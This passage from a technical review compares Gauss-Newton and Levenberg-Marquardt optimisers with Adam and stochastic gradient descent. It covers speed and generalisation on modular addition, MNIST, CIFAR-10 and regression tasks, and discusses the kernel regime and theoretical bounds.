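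However, it also ended with lower test accuracy on MNIST than first-order methods such as Adam. On addition modulo 97 with a small transformer of about 400,000 weights, a damped generalised Gauss-Newton method raised validation accuracy sooner than Adam did but stalled at about 45 per cent, while Adam reached nearly 100. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these methods tend to stay close to the kernel regime, and suggest switching to a first-order method once that regime is exhausted.

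The evidence for switching from Gauss-Newton or Levenberg-Marquardt to an Adam-type method is mixed. On MNIST, 2,000 Levenberg-Marquardt steps followed by 20,000 steps of AdamW (Adam with weight decay) matched or exceeded the accuracy of AdamW alone. But AdamW's weight decay keeps moving the weights after the data are fitted, so it may explain the recovery as much as the change of method does. In the transformer runs, which had no weight decay, switching to Adam after 3,000 steps eventually brought full accuracy, but it took about as many further steps as Adam needs from scratch, and the validation loss spiked on the way. This suggests that Gauss-Newton had not simply completed the slow first phase sooner, because then the switch should have saved time.

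Equalising the speed of different directions does not always lead to a plateau. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) keeps the principal directions of each layer's gradient and makes the weights move equally fast along all of them. On modular addition it generalised after only a few epochs, whereas ordinary gradient descent first stagnated for a long time. The paper describes the method as a carefully modified form of natural gradient descent. It works on one layer's gradient at a time and does not try to cancel the linearised residual, so an early exact fit need not stop feature learning.

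### Exact steps in deep reversible networks

*Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* (Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues) reports the largest test of exact Gauss-Newton steps on image data. It uses networks in which the input of every block can be recovered from its output. Inverting a layer's Jacobian then reduces to two easier operations, running the later blocks backwards and solving a linear least-squares problem for that layer's weights. Each of the L layers contributes 1/L of the correction. The method needs close to the same computation as gradient descent, which made it possible to train networks with 12 million weights on MNIST and 147 million on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

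On a fixed subset of 1,024 images, with full batches, Gauss-Newton reduced the training loss much faster than Adam and stochastic gradient descent. On the complete data sets with batches of 1,024, it made good progress at first and then stalled, even on the training loss. In a 1,000-epoch run on CIFAR-10, it stopped improving after about 50 epochs, and plain stochastic gradient descent overtook it. Each Gauss-Newton step lowered the loss on its own batch more than a step of the other methods did, so Buffelli and colleagues concluded that the method overfits each batch. Smaller steps, weight decay and damping did not fix the problem.

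They also found that Gauss-Newton barely changed the tangent kernel and the hidden representations, whereas Adam changed both, even though the weights moved about as much under the two methods.

These results provide less evidence about which interpolating solution is reached than the title suggests. The mini-batch runs stalled before fitting the data, so they reached no interpolating solution. The full-batch image runs fit their data quickly, but they were compared on training loss and accuracy. The CIFAR-10 runs also used random crops, so the network was not trained on a fixed set of n points.

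The step also differs from the usual one, because it cancels the linearised residual but is generally not the shortest step that does so. In the two-weight linear example above, treating each weight as a layer leads to (1.25, 2.5) instead of (2, 1). Buffelli and colleagues prove that the training loss evolves in the same way for small steps, and they concede that the methods may generalise differently at finite learning rates. The linear example shows that this difference can persist as the step size goes to zero, because the two steps differ by a vector z with Jz = 0, which leaves the training outputs unchanged but can change the outputs on new inputs.

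### Where the studies disagree

Buffelli and colleagues tried two of the remedies Arbel and colleagues proposed, and neither worked. Larger initial weights did better than smaller ones, the opposite of the result for shallow networks. When they trained with Adam for 50 epochs before switching to Gauss-Newton, the loss still stalled above the level reached by continuing with Adam. These results don't contradict Arbel and colleagues' convergence proposition, which covers the full-batch flow, because the test used finite steps on changing batches.

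The architecture may also favour an unchanged representation. Each block multiplies its trainable weights by 8,000 fixed random features of its input, which guarantees that a batch of 1,024 images has an exact step. The layer can therefore fit the batch without any change in the features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Adam learned new representations in the same network, and the pattern remained when the random expansion was removed.

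The conflict with Jiang and colleagues is smaller. To produce grokking, they enlarged the initial weights or the output scale, which puts the network in the regime where Arbel and colleagues also found kernel-like behaviour. First-order methods left that regime only after long further training. Arbel and colleagues stopped their runs once the training error fell below 10⁻⁷, so they would have missed any later improvement.

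The type of task also seems to matter. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, report that Gauss-Newton, with a line search at every step, outperformed Newton's method, Adam and Muon on regression, physics-informed learning and approximate dynamic programming. Their first regression target is the sum of a slow and a fast sine wave. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that Gauss-Newton had the lowest training loss and relative error of seven optimisers when a network of 901 weights was fitted to a rapidly oscillating function. In such problems the components with small eigenvalues carry signal, so learning them quickly helps. The three-unknown example suggests that it can hurt in image classification when the detail is noisy or ambiguous.

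On the 13-bit parity problem, Hoang found that a subspace version of Levenberg-Marquardt reached a validation accuracy of 99.6 per cent, against 99.8 for Adam. It took 37 iterations on average, against 333 epochs for Adam, but the network was under-parameterised. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent gradients. Stochastic gradient descent found flatter, better connected minima that generalised better, while L-BFGS found sharper, more isolated ones. L-BFGS is not Gauss-Newton, but the result supports the more general argument of Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, that optimisers should be chosen for the kind of solution they find as well as for their speed.

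Theory offers only a partial check on these experiments. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) bounds the test error of damped mini-batch Gauss-Newton on deep networks with smooth activations. The proof uses how little the trained network changes when one training point is replaced. The bound is tighter when the smallest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix along the path is larger. An upper bound on Gauss-Newton's test error cannot show whether gradient descent would do better or worse on the same data.
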